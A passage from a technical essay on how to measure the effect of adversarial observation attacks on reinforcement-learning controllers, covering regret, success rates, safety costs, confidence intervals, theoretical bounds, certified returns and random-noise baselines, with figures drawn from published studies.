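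Relative regret also depends on where the scale has its zero. If the building would pay €100 a day without a battery, the return could equally be recorded as the negative of the bill. A's bill rises from €50 to €70 (40 per cent) and B's from €80 to €92 (15 per cent). A now looks weaker by relative regret as well, although the controllers' behaviour is unchanged.

Dividing by the score range avoids this problem and makes tasks with different scales easier to compare. Within one task, it leaves the ranking by raw regret unchanged. Measuring time in an undesired state doesn't require a reward function, but someone has to define the state, and a slight breach counts as much as a severe one of equal length.

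Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CIVA*, report relative regret for attacks on DreamerV3, an agent that learns an internal model of its surroundings and keeps a memory between frames. Their attack reduced its score in Pong from 21 to 3, a drop of 86 per cent, and its return in a simulated walking task from 952 to 704, or 26 per cent. But Pong scores run from −21 to 21, so losing every point would be a drop of 200 per cent. Walking returns run from 0 to 1,000. Dividing each loss by the task's score range gives 43 per cent for Pong and 25 per cent for walking, which narrows the gap between the tasks from 60 percentage points to 18.

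The plots show the attack starting at step 200 of 1,000, so it could not affect the reward from the first fifth of the episode. If the walker earns reward at an even rate, the attack removed about a third of the remaining reward.

A controller can also have a small regret because its return was low even without an attack. In *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021) tested several defended controllers on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. Under PA-AD, the attack they introduce, the return of a controller defended by SA training fell from 3,632 to 2,512, and that of a controller trained against PA-AD itself fell from 6,289 to 3,840. The SA controller has the smaller regret, both in absolute terms (1,120 against 2,449) and as a share of its clean return (31 per cent against 39). Yet the controller trained against PA-AD had a higher return under attack than the SA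 controller had without one. A table of regrets should therefore also list the clean and attacked returns.

### Measured regret is a lower bound

Behzadan and Hsu define a policy's robustness through the *maximum* regret that an attacker can cause with a given number of perturbations. They estimate it by training an attacker through reinforcement learning, and concede that such training may not find the best attack. An experiment can only try some of the attacks that the budget allows, so, apart from sampling error,

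$$\text{regret under the attacks tried} \;\le\; \text{largest regret possible within the budget}$$

A low figure may therefore mean that the controller is robust or that the attack was poor.

The gap can be large. In *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues (2021) ran several attacks on the same controller for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, each with an epsilon of 0.07.

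| Attack | Mean return | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,290 | |
| Random noise | 2,850 | 440 |
| Robust Sarsa | 2,808 | 482 |
| Critic | 2,090 | 1,200 |
| Maximal action difference | 1,869 | 1,422 |
| Snooping | 1,833 | 1,457 |
| "Optimal" attack | 637 | 2,653 |
| Two-stage attack | 112 | 3,178 |

The maximal action difference attack (MAD) pushes the controller's action at every step as far as possible from the one it would choose without the attack. The "optimal" attacker, also known as SA-RL, uses reinforcement learning to find alterations that lower the return over the whole episode. In their two-stage attack, Qiaoben and colleagues first trained a policy to earn as little reward as possible, then steered the controller towards imitating it. The two-stage attack caused more than twice the regret that MAD did.

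Disrupting every decision can even prevent the worst outcome. Qiaoben and colleagues construct a grid world in which the paths to the prize and the trap both pass through one cell, where the agent has to move right. An attacker that always interferes with the preferred action makes this move less likely, so the agent reaches the trap less often. The most harmful attacker leaves the agent alone at that cell and misleads it afterwards.

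No attack in their tests was strongest in every environment. On HalfCheetah, SA-RL lowered the return to −658, while the two-stage attack lowered it only to −315. Robust Sarsa's effect was barely distinguishable from that of noise on Hopper, but it cut the HalfCheetah return from 7,102 to 339. The lowest return across several different attacks is therefore the best available estimate of the worst case.

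The same thing happened to controllers that earlier work had called robust. An SA-trained controller for the four-legged robot Ant had a return of 4,292 without an attack and 2,511 under SA-RL, a regret of 1,781. When Sun and colleagues attacked it with PA-AD at the same epsilon, its return fell to −1,296 and the regret rose to 5,588. They also report each controller's average return across five kinds of perturbation, including random noise. This controller's average of 2,855 looks reassuring even though its worst return is below zero. Adding another weak attack would raise the average further.

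Testing a controller only against the attack it was trained on can underestimate its regret, even when that attack is strong. On Hopper, a controller trained against PA-AD had a return of 3,449 with no attack, 2,521 under PA-AD and 1,529 under the older SA-RL attack. Testing it with PA-AD alone would have given a regret of 928 instead of 1,920.

By 2026 PA-AD had itself become the weaker attack in some settings. On the DreamerV3 walking task, with the same epsilon for all attacks, Wang and colleagues measured a drop of 17 per cent under PA-AD and 26 per cent under CIVA. In Pong, the drops were 19 per cent under PA-AD, 67 per cent under MAD and 86 per cent under CIVA. They attribute the difference to the agent's memory, which dilutes perturbations designed separately for each frame. CIVA keeps its perturbations consistent over time.

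CIVA's figure may not be the largest possible drop either. A variant without the smoothing step caused a 26.8 per cent drop in the walking task, slightly more than the full version's 26.1. Wang and colleagues kept the smoothing because it made the perturbation less conspicuous. Further experiments can raise the lower bound on the worst-case drop, but an upper bound requires a proof.

### How many episodes?

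Returns vary between episodes, so every measured regret is an estimate. The "±" in most results tables is the standard deviation of single episodes, which is much larger than the uncertainty of their average. With $n$ independent clean episodes and $n$ independent attacked ones, the standard error of the regret is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_c^2 + \sigma_a^2}{n}}$$

where $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_a$ are the two standard deviations. In the Hopper test these were 397 without an attack and 798 under random noise, over 50 episodes each. The standard error is 126, and a 95 per cent confidence interval for the regret of 440 runs from about 193 to 687. Noise did reduce the return. With five episodes and the same spread, the standard error would be about 400 and the interval would include zero. Robust Sarsa's return was 42 lower than that of noise, with a standard error of 167, so the test gives no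 reason to think it did more harm.

Qiaoben and colleagues used five episodes for their Atari games. One controller averaged 13,564 in the game Qbert without an attack and 14,394 under random noise. That is a regret of −830 with a standard error of about 908, so chance could easily explain it. Sun and colleagues averaged their Atari results over 1,000 episodes, which would reduce that standard error to about 64. *CIVA* averages its results over five episodes per attack and reports no measure of spread. The difference between 86 and 19 per cent in Pong is probably real. It is much less certain that CIVA, at 26 per cent in the walking task, does better than a fixed pattern added to every frame, at 23 per cent.

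Experimenters can often get more precision from the same number of episodes by *pairing* them. They start a clean run and an attacked run from the same random seed, which gives both the same starting position and, in the battery example, the same weather. Suppose the clean bills on three days are €40, €70 and €100, and the attacked bills are €45, €76 and €104. The bills differ by tens of euros from day to day, but the extra cost is always between €4 and €6. The variance of the paired difference is

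$$\sigma_d^2 = \sigma_c^2 + \sigma_a^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_c\sigma_a$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the paired returns. Pairing helps most when $\rho$ is high. It helps little if one changed action sends a robot down an entirely different path. It can also fail for a technical reason: if the attack draws from the same random-number generator as the simulator, the two runs stop sharing their random events.

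In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used a fixed list of 50 seeds for four of their simulated tasks and compared attacks with a *paired bootstrap*. This redraws the list of seeds with replacement thousands of times and calculates the average difference between attacks each time. The middle 95 per cent of those averages form the confidence interval.

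Running more episodes does not show how another controller trained in the same way would perform. Wang and colleagues used five evaluation seeds, but only one trained controller per task. Luck also affects the attacker's training, so Qiaoben and colleagues trained five versions of their reward-minimizing policy and used the median one. Choosing the strongest of many attacks is legitimate when the aim is a lower bound. But the attack with the lowest average often owes that result partly to lucky episodes, so the experimenter should measure it again on fresh seeds.

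### Safety cost

A return only includes what the designer put into the reward. In *safe reinforcement learning*, the designer adds a second signal, the safety cost, and trains the controller to earn as much reward as possible while keeping the total cost below a limit. Fan and colleagues used recordings of safe behaviour to attack such controllers without access to their parameters.

One controller drove a car in the MetaDrive simulator, and each step above 10 km/h added 1 to the cost. At the largest epsilon tested, the mean cost per episode rose from 0.01 to 11.93, while the return fell only from 256.5 to 246.7. At the two smaller epsilons, the return stayed within two points of the clean value. The relative regret never exceeded 4 per cent, so an operator watching only the return would have seen almost no sign of the attack. The cost is also an incomplete measure of safety, because it counts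 11 km/h and 30 km/h alike and excludes collisions and driving off the road, which Fan and colleagues record separately as events that end the episode.

In DroneRun, a simulated drone incurs a cost for leaving a corridor or exceeding a speed limit. Without an attack, its return was 1,137. As epsilon rose from 0.05 to 0.20, the cost under attack rose from 8.68 to 256.14, and the higher figure means violations on at least 85 per cent of the 300 steps. Over the same range, the return rose from 829 to 964, so regret fell from 308 to 173 even though the attack had become far more dangerous. The task probably rewards fast progress, so a drone that breaks the speed limit recovers some of its lost reward.

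Total cost can be just as misleading when attacks end episodes early. It is violations per step multiplied by the number of steps, and a drone that has crashed commits no further violations. In DroneCircle, where the drone must not cross a boundary, the mean cost fell from 54.8 at an epsilon of 0.05 to 43.2 at 0.10, even though the larger perturbations were not safer. Violations per step rose from 0.092 at the smallest epsilon, 0.01, to 0.264 at the largest, 0.20, and the share of episodes that ended early rose from 4 to 94 per cent.

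Fan and colleagues therefore also report the violation rate per step,

$$\frac{\sum_i C_i}{\sum_i T_i}$$

where $C_i$ is the cost of episode $i$ and $T_i$ its length, together with the share of episodes that end early. The rate would not be enough alone. A drone that crashes on its first step without crossing the boundary has a violation rate of zero.

A defence should also be judged on its clean return as well as its safety cost, because a controller that hardly moves breaks few rules. Fan and colleagues excluded one defended DroneRun controller because its clean return was near zero. Another defended controller had no violations under their attack at an epsilon of 0.10, while the undefended one had a cost of 65.6. However, this family of defences lowered clean return on DroneRun from 1,137 to 553.

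Measured safety cost is also only a lower bound on what a stronger attack could cause. In CarCircle, where a simulated car must stay within a boundary, the best defence reduced the safety cost under a black-box attack from 96.8 to 0.8. When the attack had white-box access to the defended controller, the cost rose to 7.5.

### Failed tasks

Many tasks are judged mainly by whether the robot completes them. If a completed task earns a reward of 1 and a failed one earns 0, the regret equals the increase in the failure rate. The patch attack that raised the failure rate of the robot model OpenVLA from 23.5 to 99.5 per cent therefore had a regret of 0.76. Reporting only the 99.5 per cent would attribute to the attack failures that occur without it.

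Task-level rates can differ greatly from the ASR, though the two are easy to confuse. Suppose a robot arm makes 200 decisions while carrying a cup to a table. An attacker who wants the cup in a bin attacks every decision but changes only ten, and the arm drops the cup on the floor. The ASR is 5 per cent. The robot's success rate for this episode is zero, and so is the attacker's, because the cup did not end up in the bin.

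*RAT* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports an "attack success rate" that counts outcomes of this last kind. In its manipulation tests, an attack succeeds if the object ends up within 5 cm of the place the attacker chose. The paper's own attack succeeded in 72.5 to 97.5 per cent of episodes, depending on the task. PA-AD, which did so much damage to Ant's return, never exceeded 4.5 per cent and scored zero in most of the tasks, even when Bai and colleagues trained it on the attacker's true goal. PA-AD may still have made the arm fail at its own job every time without delivering the object to the attacker's chosen place, but the table of success rates does not record how often that happened.

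Bai and colleagues argue that lost reward is too general a measure for safety. In their example, a robot collects coins near a bomb. An attack designed to minimize its return keeps it away from the coins, while a more dangerous attack drives it into the bomb. This is a good reason to count collisions, dropped objects and missed goals separately. Success at a chosen outcome is harder to compare across studies, though, because attackers pick different goals and some are much easier to reach than others. SA-RL, trained on the attacker's true goal, succeeded every time on a drawer-opening task but only 11 per cent of the time on a door-unlocking task.

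### A trial with a physical robot

Fan and colleagues also attacked a small wheeled robot on an indoor track. It drove segments of up to 300 steps, and an operator marked the moment when it left the track, which ended the segment. The cost is the share of the 300 steps on which the robot moved or turned too fast, plus the share it never drove because it had left the track. These are the results at an epsilon of 0.1:

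| Attack | Segments ending off the track | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 20 | 9.0% |
| Random noise | 0 of 5 | 8.0% |
| Policy divergence, black-box | 6 of 15 | 30.8% |
| Action difference, black-box | 4 of 10 | 34.7% |
| Fan and colleagues' attack, black-box | 17 of 19 | 65.2% |
| Fan and colleagues' attack, white-box | 5 of 5 | 81.9% |

A physical robot has delays, wheel slip and camera noise that a simulator may leave out or get wrong. Any of these could have weakened an attack designed on the attacker's own models. The black-box attack still drove the robot off the track in most segments. This is stronger evidence of practical danger than another simulated return.

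The samples are small, as they usually are when someone has to reset the robot by hand. For 17 exits in 19 segments, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 67 to 99 per cent. Random noise caused no exits in five segments, but the true exit rate could still be as high as 52 per cent. At an epsilon of 0.2, uniform noise caused no exits in another nine segments, while the white-box attack caused exits in all nine of its segments. At an epsilon of 0.1, the difference between the white-box and black-box versions of the attack, 81.9 against 65.2 per cent, could be chance ($p = 0.24$).

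The cost percentages mostly reflect how soon the robot left the track. Under the black-box attack, the median segment lasted 93 steps, and the 207 undriven steps alone amount to 69 per cent. Roughly half of the 9 per cent clean cost comes from how the cost was defined, because Fan and colleagues set the limit on turning speed at the level that the unattacked robot exceeded 5 per cent of the time.

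Conditions can also change during physical trials, so the order of the attacks can affect the results. Fan and colleagues ran four sessions over two days, each ending with an unattacked run, but did not alternate the attacks within a session. A draining battery or changing light could therefore have affected one attack more than another. They treat comparisons within the same session as the controlled evidence, and their attack had the higher mean cost in all four comparisons with the other black-box attacks.

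The robot's software compresses each camera image into 128 numbers, and the attack digitally altered those numbers along with the measured speed and turning rate. This represents an attacker with access to the robot's perception software. An attacker who could only place an object or a light in front of the camera would have to cause a similar change through the camera image, which Fan and colleagues did not attempt.

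## Evidence from theory: how changed actions become lost performance

Success rate and action error describe single decisions, while regret describes a whole episode. An exact equation relates the single-decision measures to regret and shows how an attack that changes 5 per cent of a controller's actions can do more harm than one that changes 99 per cent.

### The cost of one changed action

Let $V(s)$ be the clean policy's expected return from state $s$, and let $Q(s,a)$ be the expected return from taking action $a$ in $s$ and then following the clean policy with no further attack. The difference $V(s) - Q(s,a)$ is the expected loss in return from taking $a$ once. For the battery that stood idle in the last cheap hour, this loss was €4.

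Now follow an attacked run through the states $s_0, s_1, \dots$, in which the policy takes the actions $a'_0, a'_1, \dots$. By the definition of $Q$,

$$Q(s_t, a'_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_{t+1} + \gamma V(s_{t+1})\right]$$

so the cost at step $t$ is, on average, $V(s_t) - r_{t+1} - \gamma V(s_{t+1})$. Multiply each step's cost by $\gamma^t$ and add them up. The $\gamma V(s_1)$ subtracted at step 0 cancels the one added at step 1, and so on down the run. Only $V(s_0)$ minus the attacked return is left, and the average of that is the regret:

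$$\text{regret} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{attacked run}}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \left(V(s_t) - Q(s_t, a'_t)\right)\right]$$

This equation is the *performance difference lemma* applied to an attack. $V$ and $Q$ are those of the clean policy, but the states come from the attacked run. The equation attributes delayed damage to the action that caused it. Here, it assigns the €4 to the hour when the battery stood idle, although the bill rises only in the evening.

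To measure how much return each changed action loses, an experimenter can save the simulator's state at that decision, let the clean policy continue many times from the original action and from the changed one, and compare the average returns. Using a DQN's own value estimates takes less computation, but they can be wrong, especially in states that the controller rarely visited during training. If the policy has a memory, the saved state has to include it, because a false reading that leaves the current action unchanged can still distort later actions.

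### Many cheap changes or a few expensive ones

A deterministic policy has $V(s) = Q(s, \pi(s))$, so a step where the action stays the same adds nothing to the regret. Without discounting, this leaves

$$\text{regret} = \mathbb{E}[K] \times \bar{c}$$

where $K$ is the number of changed actions in an episode and $\bar{c}$ is the mean cost per change, pooled over all the attacked runs. The attack success rate (ASR) multiplied by the expected number of attacked steps gives $\mathbb{E}[K]$, but it contains no information about $\bar{c}$.

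Suppose two attackers each perturb all 100 steps of an episode. The first changes 99 actions, and each change lowers the return by 0.1, for a regret of 9.9. The second changes 5 actions, and each change lowers the return by 10, for a regret of 50. The second attack causes about five times as much regret, although its success rate is 5 per cent and the first attack's is 99 per cent.

In Pong, a wrong move matters much more when the ball is approaching the paddle than when it is flying away. Attackers can exploit this difference. In *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021) tested an attack that perturbs a DQN controller's observations only when, by the network's own estimates, the wrong action would reduce the expected return by more than a threshold.

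Choosing when to attack is not enough if the attacker cannot also choose which wrong action the controller takes. Qiaoben and colleagues construct a grid world where the attacker decides when to interfere, but the attack method always produces the same wrong move at the decisive cell. Neither that move nor the controller's normal one leads to the trap, so the return stays at 0 or above. An attacker who could force a different move there would lower the return to −1.

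The loss from a changed action can also be negative. If the clean policy chose a poor action, the attack may push it into a better one, making $Q(s,a')$ higher than $V(s)$. This cannot happen to an optimal policy, because no action in any state is better than the one it takes. Negative regret too large to be due to chance therefore shows that the policy was not optimal for the reward being measured, as with the *Space Invaders* controller whose score rose under attack. Helpful and harmful changes can also cancel out, leaving a high success rate and a regret near zero.

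For a stochastic policy, the expected cost at a step depends on the clean action probabilities $p$ and the attacked ones $q$:

$$\sum_a (p_a - q_a)\,Q(s,a)$$

Suppose a battery either charges or idles, and idling is worth €4 less than charging. If an attack lowers the probability of charging from 70% to 30%, the expected loss is 0.4 × €4 = €1.60.

### From action error to regret

With continuous actions nearly every action changes, so the size of the change has to replace the count. Suppose that $Q$ is *Lipschitz* in the action, which means there is a constant $L$ such that moving the action by an amount $d$ never changes the value by more than $L \times d$. Each step then costs at most $L$ times its action error. Over an episode of $N$ steps, without discounting,

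$$\text{regret} \le L \times N \times \text{MAE}$$

where MAE is the mean absolute error of the action. If an error of 1 in the charging power never costs more than €5, an MAE of 0.05 over 24 hours limits the regret to €6.

The inequality gives an upper bound on lost performance but no lower bound, since a large action error may not reduce performance at all. The constant $L$ also depends on the controller, and a smaller error can reduce performance more if the value falls more steeply. The inequality is therefore consistent with results like that of the SA-trained Ant controller, which had smaller action errors than the undefended one but a far lower return. For some tasks, $L$ is too large for the bound to be useful. A robot hand that closes a centimetre short of a cup fails the whole task, so two nearly identical actions can have very different values.

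A sharper estimate is possible near a smooth optimum. Suppose that the clean policy takes the action with the highest $Q$, and that this action lies strictly between the limits of the range. The slope of $Q$ is zero there, as at the top of a hill, so the cost of a small error depends on the curvature $k$:

$$V(s) - Q(s,a) \approx \frac{k}{2}\,(a - \pi(s))^2$$

Doubling the error quadruples the regret. The constant wobble of 0.1 and the jerk of 1.0 at every tenth step have the same MAE, but their mean squared errors are 0.01 and 0.1. If $k/2$ is 1 throughout a 100-step episode, their regrets are 1 and 10, so mean squared error is the better guide to damage in this case.

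The approximation holds for larger errors in some tasks than in others. When actions range from −1 to 1, an error of 1.0 is half the range, and the curve may have a different shape that far from its peak. If a battery should charge at full power, the best action is at the limit of the range, where the slope need not be zero, so even a small error can reduce performance in proportion to its size.

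The clean action may also be suboptimal. If $k/2$ is 1 and the controller already charges 0.2 too fast, it loses 0.04 compared with the best action. An attack that adds 0.1 raises this loss to 0.09, while one that subtracts 0.1 lowers it to 0.01. Both attacks have the same absolute and squared error, so neither measure can distinguish the harmful attack from the helpful one.

### A bound based on action probabilities

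In 2020, Zhang, Chen and colleagues, in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, proved a bound on regret that requires no knowledge of $Q$. They describe the attack as a *state-adversarial Markov decision process* (SA-MDP), in which the attacker replaces the true state $s$ with a false one, $\hat{s}$, from a permitted set $B(s)$, such as all the readings within epsilon of the true ones. Let $D$ be the largest total variation distance that the attacker can cause between clean and attacked action probabilities in any state:

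$$D = \max_s \max_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot|s), \pi(\cdot|\hat{s})\big)$$

If $\tilde{V}$ is the expected return under the strongest attack and no reward is larger than $R_{max}$ in absolute value, the published bound is

$$\max_s \left[V(s) - \tilde{V}(s)\right] \le 2\left[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right] R_{max}\, D$$

The regret equation gives a bound of the same kind directly. The expected cost at a step is at most $D$ times the gap between the best and worst $Q$ values. No return can be larger than $R_{max}/(1-\gamma)$ in absolute value, so this gap is at most $2R_{max}/(1-\gamma)$. The discount factors add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which gives

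$$\text{regret} \le \frac{2R_{max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\, D$$

An earlier result in *Optimal Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Russo and Proutiere, 2019) reduces to the same expression when the clean policy's value is as large as the rewards allow.

The published constant is slightly smaller than this one, and a two-state example shows that it is too small. Take a discount factor of 0.5. Without an attack, the controller always takes the right action in the good state and earns 1 at every step. The wrong action earns −1 and leads to a bad state, where every later step also earns −1 whatever the controller does. In the bad state, the controller picks the wrong action 10 per cent of the time. An attacker who always reports the bad state makes the controller err equally often in the good one, so $D$ is 0.1. The value of the good state falls from 2 to 1.27, a loss of 0.73. This exceeds the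 published bound of 0.6 but is within the corrected bound of 0.8. The error seems to be in the paper's appendix, where one of two terms in a step lacks a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$.

The correction hardly matters at a discount of 0.99, a common choice in practice, because it only raises the constant from 19,802 to 20,000 times $R_{max}$. Returns at this discount lie between −100 and 100 times $R_{max}$, so no attack can reduce the return by more than 200 times $R_{max}$. The bound is therefore informative only if $D$ is below 0.01 or, in general, below $1-\gamma$. If an attacker can shift a controller's action probabilities from 70/30 to 65/35 in just one state, the bound is 1,000 times $R_{max}$, five times the largest possible loss.

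For a deterministic policy, $D$ is either 0 or 1, so the bound either rules out any harm from an attack or is too loose to be informative. Zhang and colleagues give a three-state example with a discount of 0.99 and a top reward of 1. The best deterministic policy has a value of 100 in every state without an attack and 0 under the strongest attack, while the published bound allows a loss of 19,802. A policy that chooses actions at random, with the same probabilities in every state, has a $D$ of 0 and a value of 50 with or without the attack.

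Continuous policies that add normally distributed noise to their actions face a similarly strict limit. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the attack moves the mean action by a small distance $d$, the total variation distance is about $0.4\,d/\sigma$. Keeping it below 0.01 means the mean can move by no more than 0.025 standard deviations. (The paper's appendix gives a figure twice as large, because its derivation omits the factor of ½ in the definition of total variation.)

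The bound is so loose because it assumes that the largest shift in probabilities occurs at every step and that each wrong action could turn the best possible future into the worst. Suppose instead that the probabilities shift by 0.05 at every step, but the best and worst actions differ in value by only 0.5. The regret equation then limits the loss to 100 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 2.5. This calculation requires the true $Q$ values along the attacked run, which an experimenter can usually only estimate, so the result is also an estimate. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) defines the largest shift separately for each state, which at least avoids treating every state like the most vulnerable one.

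The bound has been more useful for training than for measurement. In the SA training mentioned earlier, Zhang and colleagues penalized the difference between clean and attacked action probabilities. They replaced the maximum over all states with a sum over the states visited in training, so a low penalty does not guarantee a small $D$. *Mitigating Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Vector Quantization* (2024) restates the bound with an unspecified constant, so designers can use it to see what to reduce but not to calculate the possible loss.

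Russo and Proutiere also connect regret to epsilon. If the action probabilities change by at most $M$ per unit of perturbation, then $D$ is at most $M\varepsilon$, so the upper bound on lost performance is lower for a smoother policy. In their tests at an epsilon of 0.07, a trained attacker cut performance by 30 per cent in a car-driving task with discrete actions and by 13 per cent in a version with continuous actions. They suggest that the continuous controllers lost less performance because they were smoother. But the theorem cannot explain this result, because those controllers were deterministic and any change in a deterministic controller's action makes the total variation distance 1.

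### Certified returns

A *certificate* is a proven lower bound on the return under every attack within a stated budget. Kumar and colleagues obtain one by *policy smoothing*, which adds random normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each observation before the policy receives it. The noise makes a clean observation and a slightly altered one hard to tell apart, so a small attack can change the probability of each outcome by only a limited amount.

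Their budget $B$ covers the whole episode. It is the L2 norm of all the perturbations together, and the attacker can divide it between the steps at will. If the smoothed policy reaches a given score with probability $p$ when nobody is attacking, then under any attack within the budget it still does so with probability at least

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{B}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Suppose a controller wins 95 per cent of its games with a $\sigma$ of 0.2. A budget of 0.2 guarantees that it wins at least 74 per cent, and a budget of 0.5 only 20 per cent. For tasks with many possible scores, Kumar and colleagues apply the formula at every score level and combine the results into a limit on the mean return.

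These budgets are much smaller than those in most tables of attacks. The defended Pong controller described earlier faced changes of up to 8/255 in every pixel. On a screen of 84 × 84 pixels, that allows an L2 norm of 2.6 per frame and 26 over 100 frames. A certificate with a $\sigma$ of 0.2 guarantees almost nothing at that budget. Kumar and colleagues certified a version of Pong that ends after one point, typically about 100 steps, and found that their certificates did not scale to the full game.

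*CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) certifies DQN controllers against an attacker who can perturb every step by up to $\varepsilon$ in the L2 norm, which amounts to a total budget of $\varepsilon\sqrt{H}$ over $H$ steps. One of its certificates gives a lower bound on the median return. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $H = 100$ and $\sigma = 0.2$, the median return under attack is at least the 31st percentile of the smoothed policy's returns without an attack.

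Wu and colleagues also certify individual decisions by calculating, for each state, a radius within which no perturbation can change the smoothed policy's action. If epsilon is smaller than every radius along a run, the success rate and regret are both zero. For larger epsilon, a search lists every action the attacker could cause at each step, follows all the resulting runs and takes the lowest return. The method requires an environment without randomness, and the number of runs grows quickly. In Pong, it gave a useful limit only for a narrow range of small perturbations.

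Later certificates cover more kinds of attack. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) certifies the mean return against attackers who alter either observations or actions, with budgets measured in a general family of norms that includes L2.

### Between the attack and the certificate

Measured attacks limit the worst case from one side only, and a certificate supplies the other limit. For the same policy and budget, and apart from sampling error,

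$$\text{certified return} \le \text{worst-case return} \le \text{lowest return measured}$$

Better attacks lower the right-hand side, better proofs raise the left-hand side, and the worst case is known exactly when the two are equal. Wu and colleagues report that their search-based certificate equals the return under PGD over a wide range of epsilons. They also found controllers with the same return under PGD but very different certificates. The controller with the lower certificate might have a weakness that PGD missed, or it might be just as robust but harder to certify.

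Kumar and colleagues found that their smoothed controllers did much better under attack than the certificates guaranteed, but they too could not tell whether the proof was loose or the attack weak. They showed that no better formula is possible without further assumptions about the task. But the worst case in their proof is an environment where the outcome depends on a single number in the first reading, and the attacker uses the entire budget to change it. Few real tasks are like that, so the performance a certificate guarantees on a real task may well be far below the true worst case.

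Even a trivial lower bound on the score can help bound the largest possible regret. In the car-driving task with discrete actions, each step subtracts one point and the score cannot fall below −200. Russo and Proutiere measured a mean score of −103.4 without an attack. With epsilon, here a limit on the L2 norm, set to 0.05, the mean fell to −134.6 under a gradient attack and −173.6 under their best trained attacker. The largest possible regret is therefore between 70.2, the drop under the trained attacker, and 96.6, the drop to −200. With the gradient attack alone, the lower end would have been 31.2.

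The two limits apply to the same controller only if both tests used it. Kumar and colleagues found that in Pong and a pole-balancing task, smoothed controllers had a higher certified return than the return measured for undefended controllers under attack. This is good evidence for smoothing as a defence, but it sets no lower limit on the undefended controllers' returns. The certificate holds only while the noise is on, and the noise may lower the clean return.

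## Comparison with random noise of the same size

A large regret shows that the perturbations did harm, but random perturbations of the same size may have done nearly as much. Some controllers perform badly whenever their readings are slightly off. Experimenters can check for this by repeating the attacked runs with random perturbations under the same limits. If random noise does nearly as much harm as the attack, almost any disturbance degrades the controller's performance, which is a problem even without an attacker because real sensors are always slightly off. If noise does little harm, the damage comes from how the attacker chose the perturbations.

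### Equal budgets or equal effects

The *noise ratio* usually compares effects at the same budget:

$$\text{effect ratio} = \frac{\text{regret under the attack}}{\text{regret under noise with the same } \varepsilon}$$

Success rate, action MAE or safety cost can take the place of regret. Another version holds the effect fixed and compares the budgets needed to produce it:

$$\text{budget ratio} = \frac{\varepsilon \text{ at which noise causes a given regret}}{\varepsilon \text{ at which the attack causes the same regret}}$$

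If an attack with an epsilon of 0.01 lowers the return by a tenth, and random noise lowers it as much only at an epsilon of 0.08, the budget ratio is 8. Finding this ratio takes more runs because the experimenter has to try several sizes of both the attack and the noise.

The effect ratio becomes unstable when noise causes almost no regret. Suppose the regret is 0.10 under attack and 0.002 under noise, so the ratio is 50. If a repeat of the noise runs gives a regret of 0.001, the ratio doubles to 100. Few experiments can measure regret that precisely, so the doubling means nothing. The difference between the two regrets barely changes, from 0.098 to 0.099.

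The ratio of attack success to noise success can vary widely between tasks even when the difference barely changes. In some of their robot-arm tests, Bai and colleagues tried to make the arm do the opposite of the task it had learned. In one window task, their attack succeeded in 99 per cent of episodes and uniform noise in 5.5 per cent. In one tap task, the figures were 96 and 0.5 per cent. The ratios are 18 and 192, but the differences are 93.5 and 95.5 percentage points. In the eight tasks where the attacker wanted an object moved to a chosen place, noise never succeeded, so the ratio is undefined.

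If the return is higher under noise than without it, as with the Qbert controller, the ratio of attack regret to noise regret is negative. Even when noise clearly does harm, the ratio can be very uncertain. In the Hopper test by Qiaoben and colleagues, the two-stage attack caused 7.2 times as much regret as noise, but the uncertainty in the noise regret alone means the ratio could be from about 5 to 16. It is safer to report the effect of the attack, the effect of the noise and the difference between them, since readers can still calculate the ratio from these.

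### Which noise is a fair match?

Two perturbations with the same epsilon can differ in overall size. FGSM normally moves every reading by the full epsilon. Uniform noise, drawn evenly between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, usually moves a reading by less. Its mean square is

$$\frac{1}{2\varepsilon}\int_{-\varepsilon}^{\varepsilon} x^2\,dx = \frac{\varepsilon^2}{3}$$

so its root-mean-square size is $\varepsilon/\sqrt{3}$, or about 0.58 times epsilon. An attack that uses the full epsilon is therefore 1.7 times as large as its control before its design comes into play. *Random signs*, which add either $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$ to each reading with equal probability, remove this advantage.

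According to Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2025), in *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, most earlier studies used only uniform or normal noise. They added several other kinds, which differ considerably in size at the same epsilon:

| Noise | Root-mean-square size |
|---|---|
| Exponential, with 99% of draws below ε | 0.30ε |
| Uniform between −ε and ε | 0.58ε |
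| Normal with standard deviation ε, cut off at ±ε | 0.72ε |
| Random signs | ε |

Another test used noise that changes slowly and drifts towards $+\varepsilon$ on every reading. Noise drawn independently at each step tends to cancel out over time. For example, it might raise a battery's charging power in one hour and lower it in the next, leaving the total charge almost unchanged. An attack can push the same way every hour. The slowly changing noise was meant to show whether this persistence alone explains the harm.

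For each epsilon, Andam and colleagues report whichever noise lowered the return most, which makes it a demanding control.

Noise that shifts every reading by the full limit with a random sign can be larger than the attack it is compared with, because PGD may change some readings by less than the limit and other attacks change only a few readings. One solution is to keep the size of each change the attacker made and randomize only its sign. This noise is exactly the same size as the attack, but it also changes the same readings, so the comparison tests only whether the signs of the changes matter.

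### More readings, larger ratios

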